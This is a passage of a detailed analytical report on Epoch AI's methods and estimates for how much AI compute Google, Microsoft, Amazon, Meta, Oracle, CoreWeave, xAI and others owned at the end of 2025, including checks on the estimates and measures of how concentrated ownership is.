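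In January 2024, Meta said it planned to buy 340,000 Hoppers that year, about 50% more than Omdia's later estimate of 224,000. Epoch AI estimates that 2.7 million Hoppers were sold in 2024, so Meta's share would be 12.5% based on its plan and 8.3% based on Omdia's estimate. Meta never confirmed that it carried out the plan, and it may have bought some Blackwells instead.

### Adjustments for 2025

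Epoch AI had no newer public analyst estimates for 2025, when it thinks Nvidia shipped almost three times as much compute as in 2024. It started with the 2024 shares and adjusted them to fit Nvidia's statements and the hyperscalers' capital expenditure (capex), their spending on lasting assets such as chips and buildings.

Capex is most useful for Microsoft and Meta, because both rely mainly on Nvidia for AI chips. Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the year to January 2026 was $194 billion. If Meta still accounted for 11% of that, it spent about $21 billion on Nvidia products, or 30% of its $72 billion capex in 2025. Epoch AI found that this percentage would be lower than in 2024, which seemed wrong because AI was driving the growth in Meta's capex. Raising Meta's share to 13% brings its Nvidia spending to about $25 billion, or 35% of capex, slightly above the 2024 percentage.

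Epoch AI also estimated Nvidia spending directly from total capex, which gave about 11% for Meta and 18% for Microsoft. Epoch AI considers these results consistent with the analysts' figures, but Meta's result matches its old share rather than the revised 13%. The increase to 13% therefore depends on an assumption about how Meta's capex should have developed. Meta could instead have spent more on buildings, AMD chips or its own chips.

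Capex is much less informative about Google and Amazon, which both spend heavily on their own chips. Amazon's total also includes warehouses. Google's capex in 2025 was about $18 billion higher than Meta's, but Google spent $12 billion to $13 billion on TPUs alone and probably several times that on TPU data centres as a whole. These figures are consistent with Google buying fewer Nvidia chips than Meta, but they don't determine Google's share.

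There is better evidence that neither Amazon nor Google stopped buying from Nvidia. The Information, a technology news site, reported in January 2025 that Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta had each ordered at least $10 billion worth of Blackwell racks. That is about 5% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue for 2025, and Epoch AI considers a share of 5% or less unlikely for either Amazon or Google. The four companies cancelled or delayed some of those orders after the racks had heating problems, but they presumably also bought other Nvidia chips.

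Nvidia said that large cloud providers made up about 50% of its data-centre revenue for most of 2025, but the analysts' shares for Microsoft, Amazon and Google add up to only 37%. The remaining 13 points seem to be more than Oracle can account for, so Epoch AI added about two points each to Amazon and Google. It also moved Amazon up a point and Google down a point because Bloomberg's latest estimate had Amazon ahead.

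Starting from 8% each, these steps would put Amazon at 11% and Google at 9%, but Epoch AI's summary gives both about 9%. An 11% share for Amazon would bring the four cloud providers' total to 48% or 49%, closer to what Nvidia said than the 46% or 47% implied by the summary. For the January 2026 quarter, Epoch AI scaled down all the hyperscalers' shares to total 53%.

Future estimates for Amazon should be more reliable. Nvidia said in August 2026 that AWS, Amazon's cloud division, would deploy 2 million more Nvidia GPUs by mid-2028, an average of about 250,000 a quarter. Nvidia and its customers rarely disclose purchases in this much detail.

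### Oracle

Of the five, Oracle has the least evidence for its share. Epoch AI found only one analyst estimate, Omdia's count of 125,000 Hoppers for 2024, which works out to about 5% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. For earlier years, almost the only evidence is an October 2022 announcement that Oracle would add "tens of thousands" of A100s and H100s. Since Nvidia sold over a million GPUs in 2023, this suggests a share of a few percent.

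Epoch AI estimated Oracle's share of Nvidia's 2025 data-centre revenue by comparing Oracle's capex with Meta's. Oracle's capex rose from about $11 billion in 2024 to about $35 billion in the four quarters to November 2025. The latter figure is roughly half of Meta's, which would give Oracle about 6% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. Epoch AI raised this to between 7% and 8% because Oracle leases its data centres and says the "vast majority" of its capex goes on equipment, so a dollar of its capex should buy more chips than a dollar of Meta's, which also pays for buildings.

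Epoch AI checked the estimate of Oracle's share against the Abilene site. A share of 7% to 8% implies that Oracle bought just over 500,000 H100e in the first three quarters of 2025. Abilene had about 250,000 installed by September, or about half of that total. That sounds plausible for Oracle's main site for its largest customer, but so would a third or two-thirds. The check would therefore reveal a very bad estimate but not an error of two or three percentage points.

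The Financial Times report on Abilene is of little help because the cost it gives for 400,000 GB200 chips, $40 billion, seems too high. At the usual price of less than $50,000 per GPU, including networking, the chips would cost about $20 billion. The $40 billion figure also exceeds Oracle's entire capex for the year.

### From revenue shares to chips

A company that accounts for 13% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue may own more or less than 13% of its chips. Data-centre revenue also includes networking equipment. Epoch AI assumes that hyperscalers buy this equipment in proportion to their chips, and that they buy the same mix of chip models as Nvidia's other customers outside China. Hyperscalers may get new chips sooner than other customers, but some neoclouds also get them early.

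Epoch AI does correct for price. SemiAnalysis reports that hyperscalers pay 5% to 10% less for Hopper and Blackwell servers than two groups of neoclouds do. Suppose that ordinary customers pay a price *p* per chip, that hyperscalers get a discount *d*, and that hyperscalers buy a fraction *h* of all chips. The average price is then

$$h \, p(1-d) + (1-h)\,p = p(1-hd)$$

Dividing revenue by this average price gives too few chips for a hyperscaler, because it actually pays *p*(1 − *d*). The correction is the ratio of the two prices:

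$$\text{discount factor} = \frac{p(1-hd)}{p(1-d)} = \frac{1-hd}{1-d}$$

With *h* = 50% and a 5% discount, the factor is 0.975 ÷ 0.95 = 1.026. With a 10% discount, it is 0.95 ÷ 0.90 = 1.056. A company with 13% of the revenue would have between 13.3% and 13.7% of the chips. The hyperscalers' lower prices also reduce the average price, so the factor is smaller than the discount alone would produce. If hyperscalers bought 60% of the chips, a 10% discount would give a factor of 1.044.

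Strictly, *h* should be the hyperscalers' share of chips, but the 50% is their share of revenue. Correcting this lowers the factor for a 10% discount from 1.056 to 1.053, a negligible difference. It matters more how closely the neoclouds in SemiAnalysis's comparison resemble Nvidia's other customers, but even doubling the discount to 20% would raise the factor only to 1.125.

### TPUs, Trainium and AMD's chips

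Epoch AI assigns every TPU through 2025 to Google and every Trainium chip to Amazon, because it knows of no deliveries to other owners in that period.

This avoids guesswork about shares, but any error in the number of chips goes entirely into one company's total. Without the March 2026 cut in the Trainium2 estimate, for example, Amazon's total would have been more than 700,000 H100e too high. Epoch AI estimates Google's TPUs at almost 4 million H100e, with an interval from 3.1 million to 4.5 million. TPUs make up most of Google's roughly 5 million H100e, so its total depends much more on the TPU count than on how Nvidia's sales are divided. Cutting Google's share of Nvidia's revenue from 9% to 5% would lower that total by only about a tenth.

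AMD's customers are harder to identify. Omdia estimated that in 2024 Meta bought about 50% of AMD's main AI chip, the MI300X, while Microsoft bought 30% and Oracle just over 10%. Epoch AI considers these shares high because two buyers rarely take 80% of a product. It found no better estimates, so it extended these to 2025 with wide ranges, such as 30% to 60% for Meta. It assigns none of AMD's AI chips to Google or Amazon, which both considered offering them to cloud customers but decided not to because demand was weak.

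AMD supplied about 5% of new compute in mid-2025, so the range for Meta amounts to about 1.5% of the world's new compute, which is small relative to the world total but not relative to Meta's own compute.

### Checking the estimates

Epoch AI publishes its code, its assumed shares and the resulting data. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* (2026) offers the data as a download and gives a short Python command that loads the holdings by chip designer. Two other tables list holdings by chip model and purchases by quarter. A reader can change any assumption and run the model again, but some of the assumptions are easier to test than others:

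| Assumption | Main basis | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperscalers' combined share | Nvidia's statements | Compare with Nvidia's Hyperscale revenue |
| Split among Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Google in 2024 | Bloomberg and Omdia | Needs the analysts' own data |
| Changes to the split in 2025 | Epoch AI's judgement, informed by capex | Rerun with the 2024 shares |
| Oracle's share | One Omdia figure, capex and judgement | Compare with Oracle's known sites |
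| Hyperscaler discount | SemiAnalysis | Rerun with discounts from 0% to 10% |
| Google owns all TPUs, Amazon all Trainiums | No known outside deliveries through 2025 | Look for sales in company accounts |
| AMD's customers | One Omdia estimate | Rerun with different shares |

The split among the four largest buyers is the most important assumption that outsiders can't check. Omdia and Bloomberg sell their research, and Epoch AI works from the part that has become public, so rerunning its code would not reveal whether Omdia had miscounted Microsoft's chips. Epoch AI warns that its dataset is no substitute for the proprietary research.

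By Epoch AI's figures for Oracle, one percentage point of Nvidia's sales in the first three quarters of 2025 equalled about 70,000 H100e. Lowering Meta's assumed share from 13% back to 11% would therefore remove about 140,000 H100e from its estimate for that period. The uncertainty interval for Google's TPUs is ten times as wide as that change.

The simplest check is to add up all the owners' chips and compare the result with the total in the sales dataset, which should be the same. At first the totals differed because Epoch AI had counted some of Oracle's Nvidia chips twice, once under Oracle and once under "Other". This inflated the world total by about 1 million H100e, or 5%, until Epoch AI corrected it nine days after the launch. "Other" is particularly prone to such errors because Epoch AI calculates it by subtracting the named owners' chips from the total.

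Comparing two companies' confidence intervals can also mislead readers, because the intervals can overlap even when one company certainly owns more chips. Suppose Nvidia has sold between 10 million and 15 million H100e, and company A has 21% of them and company B 15%. A then owns between 2.1 million and 3.15 million, and B between 1.5 million and 2.25 million. The ranges overlap, but A owns more whatever the total is. Epoch AI notes that its intervals for Nvidia chips can overlap in this way because they combine uncertainty about total sales with uncertainty about each company's share. To estimate how likely one hyperscaler is to have more chips than another, a reader has to compare the two within each run of the model.

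## Counting chips from electrical power and individual sites

Epoch AI's hyperscaler estimates start from what the vendors sold. Its estimates for CoreWeave and xAI start from their data centres, because both companies have disclosed how much power their equipment draws or which chips they installed. Converting power into chips takes one division:

$$\text{chips} = \frac{\text{IT power}}{\text{IT power per chip}}$$

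IT power is the electricity that a data centre's computing equipment can draw, excluding cooling and lighting. The IT power per chip is higher than the chip's rating because servers also contain ordinary processors, memory and networking equipment. An H100 is rated at 700 watts, but each one in a data centre needs about 1,470 watts of IT power.

### CoreWeave

CoreWeave disclosed both its power and its number of GPUs in its S-1, the document a US company files before selling shares to the public. CRN's *Seven Things To Know About CoreWeave’s S-1* reports that its GPUs at the end of 2024 were mostly Hoppers, spread over 32 data centres. The filing also covers the two previous years:

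| End of year | GPUs | Power | Average per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 17,000 | 10 MW | 588 W |
| 2023 | 53,000 | 70 MW | 1,321 W |
| 2024 | 250,000 | 360 MW | 1,440 W |

CoreWeave added 197,000 GPUs and 290 MW in 2024, or 1,472 watts per added GPU. Epoch AI uses this figure as the IT power of an H100 or H200, since Hoppers made up 95% of the GPUs Nvidia sold that year and CoreWeave didn't deploy Blackwells until early 2025. CoreWeave's fleet-wide average would be less suitable because it includes older chips that use less power.

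Epoch AI had to assume that CoreWeave's megawatts exclude cooling. The figure of 1,472 watts per GPU supports that assumption, because an H100 server draws 1,275 watts per GPU, or 1,454 watts with a 14% allowance for other computing equipment. If CoreWeave had included cooling, the figure should have been 20% to 40% higher, based on the allowances Epoch AI uses elsewhere.

For 2023, Epoch AI assumed that CoreWeave retired half of its 17,000 older GPUs, which freed up 5 MW. On that assumption, the new chips used 65 MW, enough for about 44,200 H100s. Subtracting the 8,500 remaining older GPUs from the reported total of 53,000 gives 44,500, which is within 1% of the power-based estimate.

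For 2025, CoreWeave reported its power every quarter but not its GPUs. It had 420 MW at the end of March, 470 MW in June, 590 MW in September and 850 MW in December. The company's results, published on Business Wire, confirm that it added about 260 MW in the last quarter alone. How much compute that represents depends on the chips:

| Chip | Rated power | IT power per GPU | H100e per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
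| H100 or H200 | 700 W | 1,472 W | 679 |
| B200 | 1,200 W | 2,080 W | 1,216 |
| B300 | 1,400 W | 2,258 W | 1,120 |

CoreWeave would have added 177,000 H100e if it had filled the 260 MW with H100s, or 316,000 if it had used B200s. Epoch AI assumed that CoreWeave bought the same mix of chips as Nvidia's other customers outside China, and that it installed them some time after Nvidia booked the sale. Epoch AI set this lag at one quarter for the first half of 2025, which fits when CoreWeave first offered new chips to customers. It then shortened the lag to 0.8 quarters, and to 0.4 quarters (about five weeks) at the end of the year, because leaving billions of dollars' worth of GPUs idle would be very expensive and because CoreWeave said it had deployed more than 50,000 Blackwells within weeks of getting access to a building.

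On these assumptions, the 490 MW that CoreWeave added in 2025 powered about 247,000 GPUs, or roughly 530,000 H100e. Adding 249,000 GPUs from 2023 and 2024 gives 497,000 GPUs and 781,000 H100e. The 249,000 is about 8,000 more than the sum of the yearly additions described above, which changes the total by only 1%.

The 90% interval for the total, 758,000 to 805,000 H100e, seems too narrow. It allows for errors in Nvidia's overall chip mix, the lag and the power of each Blackwell, but not for the possibility that CoreWeave's mix differed from Nvidia's. If CoreWeave had added only B200s in 2025, its total would be about 845,000 H100e. That is an extreme case, but CoreWeave offered Blackwell racks soon after Nvidia started selling them, so its chips may well have been newer than average.

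CoreWeave also owned chips that it hadn't yet switched on. Epoch AI estimated their number from the power CoreWeave would add in early 2026. The company expected to double its capacity during 2026, to about 1.7 GW, and to spend 17% to 23% of the year's capex in the first quarter. This suggests it would add 145 to 200 MW in that quarter. Assuming chips arrive 0.4 quarters before they are switched on, CoreWeave would already have had the chips for about 40% of that new capacity by the start of the year. That share is 58 to 80 MW, enough for roughly 30,000 Blackwells.

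Epoch AI counts 852,000 H100e of chips owned, 71,000 more than it counts as running. Its written explanation gives the difference as 79,000 GPUs, but the unit should probably be H100e, because its GPU count is only 23,000 higher for chips owned (520,000) than for chips running (497,000).

### How much the CoreWeave checks prove

Epoch AI tested its estimate of CoreWeave's GPU fleet against the company's revenue. It assumed that Hoppers rent for $2 an hour and Blackwells for $3, that customers rent 80% of the available hours, and that new GPUs come online steadily during each quarter. Under these assumptions, the estimated fleet would have generated $4.93 billion in revenue in 2025, with a 90% interval of $4.65 billion to $5.23 billion. CoreWeave's actual revenue was $5.1 billion.

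This is a weaker test of the 2025 estimate than it looks. The 249,000 GPUs from earlier years would have earned about $3.5 billion of the $4.93 billion, and their number comes almost directly from CoreWeave's filing. More than half of the power added in 2025 arrived in the last quarter, too late to earn more than about $0.3 billion. An error of a third in Epoch AI's estimate of that quarter's GPUs would therefore change the implied revenue by only about 2%. A small change in the assumed rental prices would have a larger effect.

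A second check compares CoreWeave with Oracle's site in Abilene, which Epoch AI estimated had 590 MW and 510,000 H100e in March 2026, or 864 H100e per megawatt. At that ratio, CoreWeave's 850 MW would hold 734,000 H100e, which is within 6% of the estimate for CoreWeave, but probably by coincidence. Abilene uses Blackwells, which should provide well over 1,000 H100e per megawatt, while Hoppers take up about 40% of CoreWeave's power. Abilene's ratio was probably low in March because the site had power for more chips than Oracle had installed. Epoch AI later put the site at 824 MW and 1,019,000 H100e, or about 1,240 per megawatt.

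The best support for the CoreWeave estimate is the company's own disclosure of its GPUs through 2024 and its power through 2025. Converting the 2025 power into H100e is less certain, but the total would be wrong by more than about 10% only if CoreWeave had a very unusual mix of chips.

### xAI's two sites

Epoch AI estimated that xAI owned about 550,000 H100e at the end of 2025 by adding up its two large data centres near Memphis. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* lists 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 30,000 B200s at the first site, based mainly on Elon Musk's posts on X. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* takes its figure of about 110,000 GB200 GPUs, a version of the B200, from SpaceX's own S-1. At 2.53 H100e per Blackwell:

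$$\underbrace{200{,}000 + 30{,}000 \times 2.53}_{\text{Colossus 1: } 276{,}000} \;+\; \underbrace{110{,}000 \times 2.53}_{\text{Colossus 2: } 278{,}000} \;\approx\; 554{,}000 \text{ H100e}$$

Outside evidence supports both halves. When Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to rent all of Colossus 1, it said the site had over 220,000 GPUs and more than 300 MW. Epoch AI's figures are 230,000 GPUs and 340 MW. At Colossus 2, SemiAnalysis' *xAI's Colossus 2* counted 119 air-cooled chillers in August 2025, before the site was running, and estimated that they could cool about 200 MW of equipment, enough for roughly 110,000 GB200s.

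The total leaves out a smaller xAI data centre in Atlanta with a reported 12,000 GPUs. Even if these were all Blackwells, they would add only about 30,000 H100e. The total could also miss chips that xAI had received but not yet installed. Colossus 2 doubled in size by early April 2026, and some of the new chips might have arrived before the end of December.

Site estimates can also fall when ownership hasn't changed. Epoch AI lowered its figure for Colossus 1 from 276,000 to 209,000 H100e in September 2025 because xAI had removed some chillers, then raised it again in November when new cooling and power equipment was due to be ready. xAI presumably owned the same chips throughout, so an ownership total based on the September figure would have been 67,000 H100e too low.

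### Estimating a site from outside

Few companies publish as much as CoreWeave or xAI. For most sites, Epoch AI estimates IT power from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images, since nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat:

$$\text{IT power} = \frac{\text{cooling capacity per unit} \times \text{number of units}}{\text{cooling overhead}}$$

The overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting. At one building in Omaha, Nebraska, Google has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Epoch AI estimates their total cooling capacity at 210.5 MW, using a model based on the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. A permit for the building lists a water flow equivalent to about 212 MW.

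Where Epoch AI had another estimate of a site's power, its cooling model gave between 77% and 118% of that figure. The researchers had adjusted the model using the same reference data, so it may do worse at new sites. They expect 80% of their power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The model can also be far off if the researchers misidentify the equipment. When they mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft building in Wisconsin for cooling towers, they got 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. The model doesn't work for Amazon's standard data centres because they have no obvious cooling equipment outside.

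Local permits help fill these gaps. Data centres usually need an air-quality permit for their diesel backup generators, and the application lists how many generators there are and how much power each can supply. Backup power roughly matches peak demand at many sites, but at the largest AI data centres it is increasingly often much lower. Epoch AI had six sources for Abilene, which implied between 139 and 190 MW per building, including cooling, and it settled on 147 MW.

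Power doesn't reveal the type of chip. Where Epoch AI has to infer the type from the owners dataset, it assumes that chips start running one quarter after their sale. The type can make a large difference to a site's compute. Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, has more IT power than Abilene (about 1,037 MW compared with 824 MW) but less compute (818,000 H100e compared with 1,019,000), because it has many Trainium2 chips, which do less 8-bit arithmetic per watt than Blackwells. A satellite image can therefore provide fairly independent evidence of how much hardware a company is running, but much less of how many H100e it has.

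Outsiders can reproduce only part of this work. SemiAnalysis also uses satellite images, but sells its data-centre model to companies. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* points out that Epoch AI publishes its method but doesn't explain in detail how to analyse the images.

### Public lists of sites

Counting a company's chips site by site works for xAI because nearly all its chips are in two places. To do the same for every company, researchers would need a complete list of the world's AI data centres, but the three main public lists are all far from complete. One of them, the *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026), is from Air Street Press, the publishing arm of a venture capital firm.

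| List | What it includes | Size | Estimated coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Trends in AI Supercomputers* | Systems with at least 1% of the leading system's performance when they started running | 501 systems, 2019 to early 2025 | 10–20% of world performance |
| Epoch AI's data-centre dataset | Large sites, mostly opened since 2024 or under construction | 99 sites, late 2026 | 46% of deployed compute |
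| Air Street Press' index | Nvidia GPU clusters | About 581,000 deployed Hoppers and Blackwells, July 2026 | None given |

For *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz and colleagues compiled a list of systems from public sources, including web searches, company announcements, the Top500 list of supercomputers and records of the systems that trained well-known AI models. Their list includes about half of the systems used for the 25 largest training runs, but only about 15% of the chips held by the largest companies. It has few of Google's TPUs because Google says little about where it installs them. The paper gives shares for countries and for the public and private sectors but doesn't rank companies. A ranking based on such uneven coverage would partly measure how much each company publishes.

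Pilz and colleagues think their overall distribution is broadly representative, but it probably overstates the public sector's share. In their data, that share fell from about 60% of performance in 2019 to under 20% in 2025. If the list covers 15% of the world's compute and a fifth of that is public, the public systems on it have 3% of the world's compute. If the list included every public system, the sector's true share would be 3% rather than 20%. It probably misses some, but governments and universities tend to publicise their supercomputers, so the true share is likely to be well below 20%.

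Epoch AI's *GPU clusters* dataset covers a broad range of systems, which is why it now has that name. Epoch AI hides the names of Chinese systems and rounds their specifications, so the dataset can't show which Chinese companies own the most chips.

### Coverage of Epoch AI's data-centre dataset

Epoch AI's newer dataset starts with the largest sites. Its announcement, *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, listed 13 US sites with about 2.5 million H100e, or around 15% of the compute delivered worldwide. Liang (2026) reported in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* that by July 2026 the dataset covered more than 60 sites that were operating or under construction. Together they represented about 12 million H100e, "roughly 27% of the world's deployed AI compute".

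The figures of 12 million H100e and 27% of deployed compute can't both refer to running chips. Together they imply that about 44 million H100e were running worldwide in July, which is more than vendors had sold by then, based on an extrapolation from chip sales. The 12 million therefore probably includes planned capacity at sites under construction.

The 27% figure almost certainly excludes sites under construction, because Epoch AI counted only operating chips when it calculated a similar figure, 26%, for the end of March 2026. It divided the 5.2 million H100e then operating at the sites it tracks by the 20.2 million that vendors had sold through December, assuming that chips take three months to install.

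Coverage then rose to an estimated 44% in September, when the list had 86 sites, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Much of that increase must have come from adding sites that already existed, since companies could not have built so many in two months. Growth in the dataset's total is therefore a poor guide to growth in the world's compute.

The latest coverage estimate, 46% on 3 December 2026, has a 90% interval of 30% to 79%, so the world's deployed compute could be 1.3 to 3.3 times what the dataset contains.

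The missing sites also affect some owners much more than others. The dataset mostly leaves out data centres that opened before 2024, and researchers can easily overlook sites below 100 MW. CoreWeave's data centres averaged 11 MW at the end of 2024. In the mid-2026 version of the dataset, CoreWeave's recorded sites had about 40,000 H100e at the end of 2025, or 5% of the 781,000 it was running. The same version includes both of xAI's large sites. It lists about 810,000 H100e for Microsoft, roughly one and a half times as much as for xAI, but Epoch AI's ownership estimates imply that Microsoft had about seven times as much Nvidia compute as xAI.

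### Why lists of sites miss most Hoppers

Air Street Press's index counted 460,904 Hopper chips in operation on 1 July 2026. Nvidia had shipped 4 million outside China by the previous October, so the index includes about 12% of them. Installation delays explain very little of the gap, because the index lists 1,328 more Hoppers as being installed.

Most of the missing chips probably belong to companies that don't publish their clusters. The index uses company filings, supercomputer lists, the trade press and similar sources, and Air Street Press doesn't guess at cloud companies' undisclosed GPU counts. Public supercomputers are much easier to count because their operators generally publish exact specifications. For example, the index can list 23,536 GPUs for JUPITER in Germany. A cloud company may have far more GPUs but spread them over dozens of sites and describe only a few.

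Six entries account for almost 90% of the tracked Hoppers:

| Owner or system | Tracked Hoppers |
|---|---|
| xAI, Colossus 1 | 200,000 |
| Tesla, Cortex | about 66,000 |
| Meta, two or more clusters | 49,152 |
| CoreWeave, one cluster | 42,000 |
| Voltage Park | 24,000 |
| JUPITER | 23,536 |

This leaves about 56,000 for everyone else. Even if all of them belonged to Microsoft, the index would include only an eighth of the 485,000 Hoppers that Omdia estimated Microsoft bought in 2024 alone. The index would also put xAI's share of the world's Hoppers at 43%, although xAI's 200,000 are only about 5% of what Nvidia shipped.

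Air Street Press's index counts running chips separately from those being installed or only announced. This matters most for Grace-Blackwell systems, which combine Blackwell GPUs with Nvidia's own CPUs. The index lists 100,128 of these GPUs as running, 308,640 as being installed and 1.66 million as announced. Counting them all as running would overstate the total about 20-fold.

But the labels can be badly out of date. In July 2026, the index listed about 110,000 GPUs at Colossus 2 as still being installed, but Epoch AI thinks the first 110,000 were running by October 2025 and that the site had four times as much compute by mid-June 2026. Epoch AI also estimates that Abilene had 510,000 H100e that spring, or about 200,000 Blackwells, which is twice as many as the index lists for all running Grace-Blackwell systems worldwide. The index's finding that under 5% of these GPUs were running therefore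 seems to reflect slow reporting as well as slow construction.

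## How concentrated chip ownership is

Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle together owned a little under half. Epoch AI attributes Google's lead to its TPUs, which provide around three-quarters of its compute. The other four rely mainly on Nvidia chips. The table uses a world total of 20 million H100 equivalents (H100e).

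| Owner | H100e, end of 2025 | Share | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 5.0 million | 25% | 4.4–5.8 million |
| Microsoft | 3.4 million | 17% | 3.2–3.6 million |
| Amazon | 2.5 million | 12.5% | 2.3–2.7 million |
| Meta | 2.25 million | 11% | 2.05–2.45 million |
| Oracle | 1.05 million | 5% | 0.85–1.25 million |
| Chinese companies, official purchases | 1.05 million | 5% | 1.35–2.65 million with smuggled chips |
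| CoreWeave | 0.85 million | 4% | 0.81–0.87 million |
| xAI | 0.55 million | 3% | 0.55–0.58 million |
| Other | 3.35 million | 17% | 1.75–3.05 million without smuggled chips |

The ranges have different meanings. CoreWeave's is Epoch AI's 90% interval. Google's uses Epoch AI's interval for TPUs and holds the estimate for its Nvidia chips fixed. For the other four hyperscalers, the range shows the effect of a two-percentage-point error in the company's assumed share of Nvidia's 2025 sales, which is the size of the adjustment Epoch AI made for Meta. Each point equals roughly 100,000 H100e. xAI's upper figure includes its small Atlanta site. Oracle's estimate is "just over 1 million", and using 1.05 million makes the five hyperscalers' shares add up to 71%.

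The "Other" category has about as much compute as Microsoft, but many owners share it. Epoch AI's *FAQ* lists neoclouds such as Nebius, Nscale and Lambda, businesses that buy their own chips, and research laboratories. It also lists "sovereign AI", Nvidia's term for projects that non-US governments support. Sovereign projects accounted for around 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025, but companies seem to own most of them, so they overlap with the neoclouds. Tesla is also in this category and reported 120,000 H100e of training capacity in September 2025, less than 1% of the world total.

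CoreWeave has cited an outside estimate that it is larger than the next 15 neoclouds in the US and Europe combined. If so, those 15 hold at most a quarter of "Other". Epoch AI thinks neoclouds may own most of the Nvidia compute it can't assign to an owner. Both can be true only if a lot of this compute belongs to very small neoclouds or to neoclouds in other regions.

Some of this compute may have been smuggled into China. Epoch AI estimates that between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100e of Nvidia chips reached mainland China in 2024 and 2025 in violation of US export controls. It assumes none of them came from the hyperscalers' purchases, so reassigning them to China would shrink "Other" and leave the top-five share unchanged.

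### The top-five share over time

According to Epoch AI, the five hyperscalers' share rose from 63% in the first quarter of 2024 to 71% in the last quarter of 2025. An eight-point rise may suggest that they were buying nearly everything, but their share of new chips was only slightly above 71%. If the world's stock grew 3.3-fold a year, it was about 2.5 million H100e in early 2024. The five companies' share of the chips sold between the two dates was then:

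$$\frac{0.71 \times 20 - 0.63 \times 2.5}{20 - 2.5} \approx 72\%$$

The result hardly depends on the starting stock. It would be 73% with 4 million H100e instead of 2.5 million. The stock grows so fast that most of it is always new, so the top five's share of the stock soon catches up with their share of recent purchases, and it had almost done so by the end of 2025. The top-five share can rise much further only if the five take a larger part of new chips than they did in 2024 and 2025.

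Part of the rise may also come from gaps in the early data. Epoch AI counts Google's TPUs only from 2023, and its coverage of other chips is weaker before then. If it missed 200,000 H100e of older TPUs, including them would raise the early 2024 share from 63% to about 66% but the later share by only 0.3 points, so the true increase could be smaller than eight points.

Epoch AI has published other figures for the same share. In a short post about the dataset, it put the share at "about two-thirds", up from around 60% at the start of 2024. This looks like an earlier version of the 71%, from before Epoch AI corrected its double-counting of Oracle's chips. Dividing the five companies' 14.2 million by the inflated world total of 21 million gives 68%. Leaving out Oracle would give 66%, but that explanation is less likely because the post names Oracle as one of the five. Epoch AI's launch announcement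 gives "over 70%" but is dated before the correction, so Epoch AI presumably updated the text later.

Two other figures near 60% measure different things. Epoch AI estimates that the five companies own around 60% of the compute from Nvidia chips, which excludes Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainiums. Epoch AI also says that Nvidia chips provide "over 60%" of all compute, whoever owns them.

Epoch AI doesn't count some chips, which it estimates make up less than 10% of the world's compute. Including them could raise or lower the five hyperscalers' 71% share. If the uncounted chips made up a full 10% and the five hyperscalers owned all of them, the share would be 74%. If the five owned none, it would be 64%. The true share is probably much closer to 71% than to either extreme, because the uncounted chips probably make up well under 10% of compute and some are Meta's and Microsoft's own chips.

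Epoch AI's totals include retired chips, but this makes even less difference to the top-five share. If every owner had scrapped all its chips more than two years old, that share would rise by about one percentage point, because the top five held a smaller share of the older chips.

A larger error could come from the assumed split of Nvidia's sales. For the year to January 2026, the restated Hyperscale share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue was about nine percentage points higher than the share Epoch AI assumed for the top five companies. If the category contains only these five, they own roughly 800,000 to 900,000 H100e more than estimated, and their share of the world's compute is about 75%. Errors in the TPU count affect that share less, because they change the world total as well as Google's holdings. The top-five share ranges from 70% to 72% across Epoch AI's interval for TPUs.

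### The HHI for owners and for vendors

The top-five share doesn't reflect Google's lead over the other four, but the HHI does. Squaring the shares of the seven named companies gives:

$$25^2 + 17^2 + 12.5^2 + 11.25^2 + 5.25^2 + 4.26^2 + 2.75^2 \approx 1{,}250$$

Google contributes 625 of these points, half of the total. Oracle, CoreWeave and xAI together contribute only 53.

The owners in "Other" and the Chinese companies also add something, but how much depends on their individual sizes. If all of them are tiny, they add almost nothing, and the HHI is about 1,250. For an upper limit, suppose that no owner in "Other" is larger than CoreWeave, which Epoch AI thinks is probably the sixth-largest owner of Nvidia chips. When a group has a total share *T* and no member has more than *m*, its squared shares add up to at most *T* × *m*:

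$$16.75 \times 4.26 \approx 71$$

Treating all the Chinese companies as one adds at most another 28 points. The HHI for owners is therefore between about 1,250 and 1,350. Squaring the share of "Other" as if it were one company would add 281 points instead of 71 and give a misleading total of about 1,560.

Uncertainty in the number of TPUs affects measured concentration about as much as the make-up of "Other" does. The seven named companies contribute about 1,170 points at the low end of Epoch AI's interval for TPUs and about 1,350 at the high end.

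The HHI for vendors is more than three times as high. Nvidia's 65% of all compute and the 18% from Google's TPUs alone give:

$$65^2 + 18^2 = 4{,}225 + 324 = 4{,}549$$

The remaining 17% comes mainly from Amazon, AMD and Huawei. This share would add about 96 points to the vendors' HHI if three vendors split it equally, and 289 if a single vendor held all of it, so the total is between about 4,550 and 4,840. Two equal vendors and a very small third one would produce an HHI of 4,650. The owners' HHI corresponds to between seven and eight equal companies.

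This calculation treats TPUs and Trainiums as competing with Nvidia's chips, although through 2025 customers could only rent them from Google or Amazon. If it counted only chips that other companies could buy, Nvidia's share would be about 84%, and the HHI would be above 7,000.

Ownership is less concentrated than the vendor market mainly because Nvidia sells to many customers. Nvidia's 65% share contributes 4,225 points to the vendor total, but five hyperscalers, CoreWeave, xAI, dozens of neoclouds and various Chinese companies own its chips. Microsoft, the largest buyer, owns Nvidia chips that make up at most 17% of the world's compute, which would contribute 289 points to the owner total. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia supports neoclouds, including by investing in them, to prevent a few powerful buyers from dominating the market.

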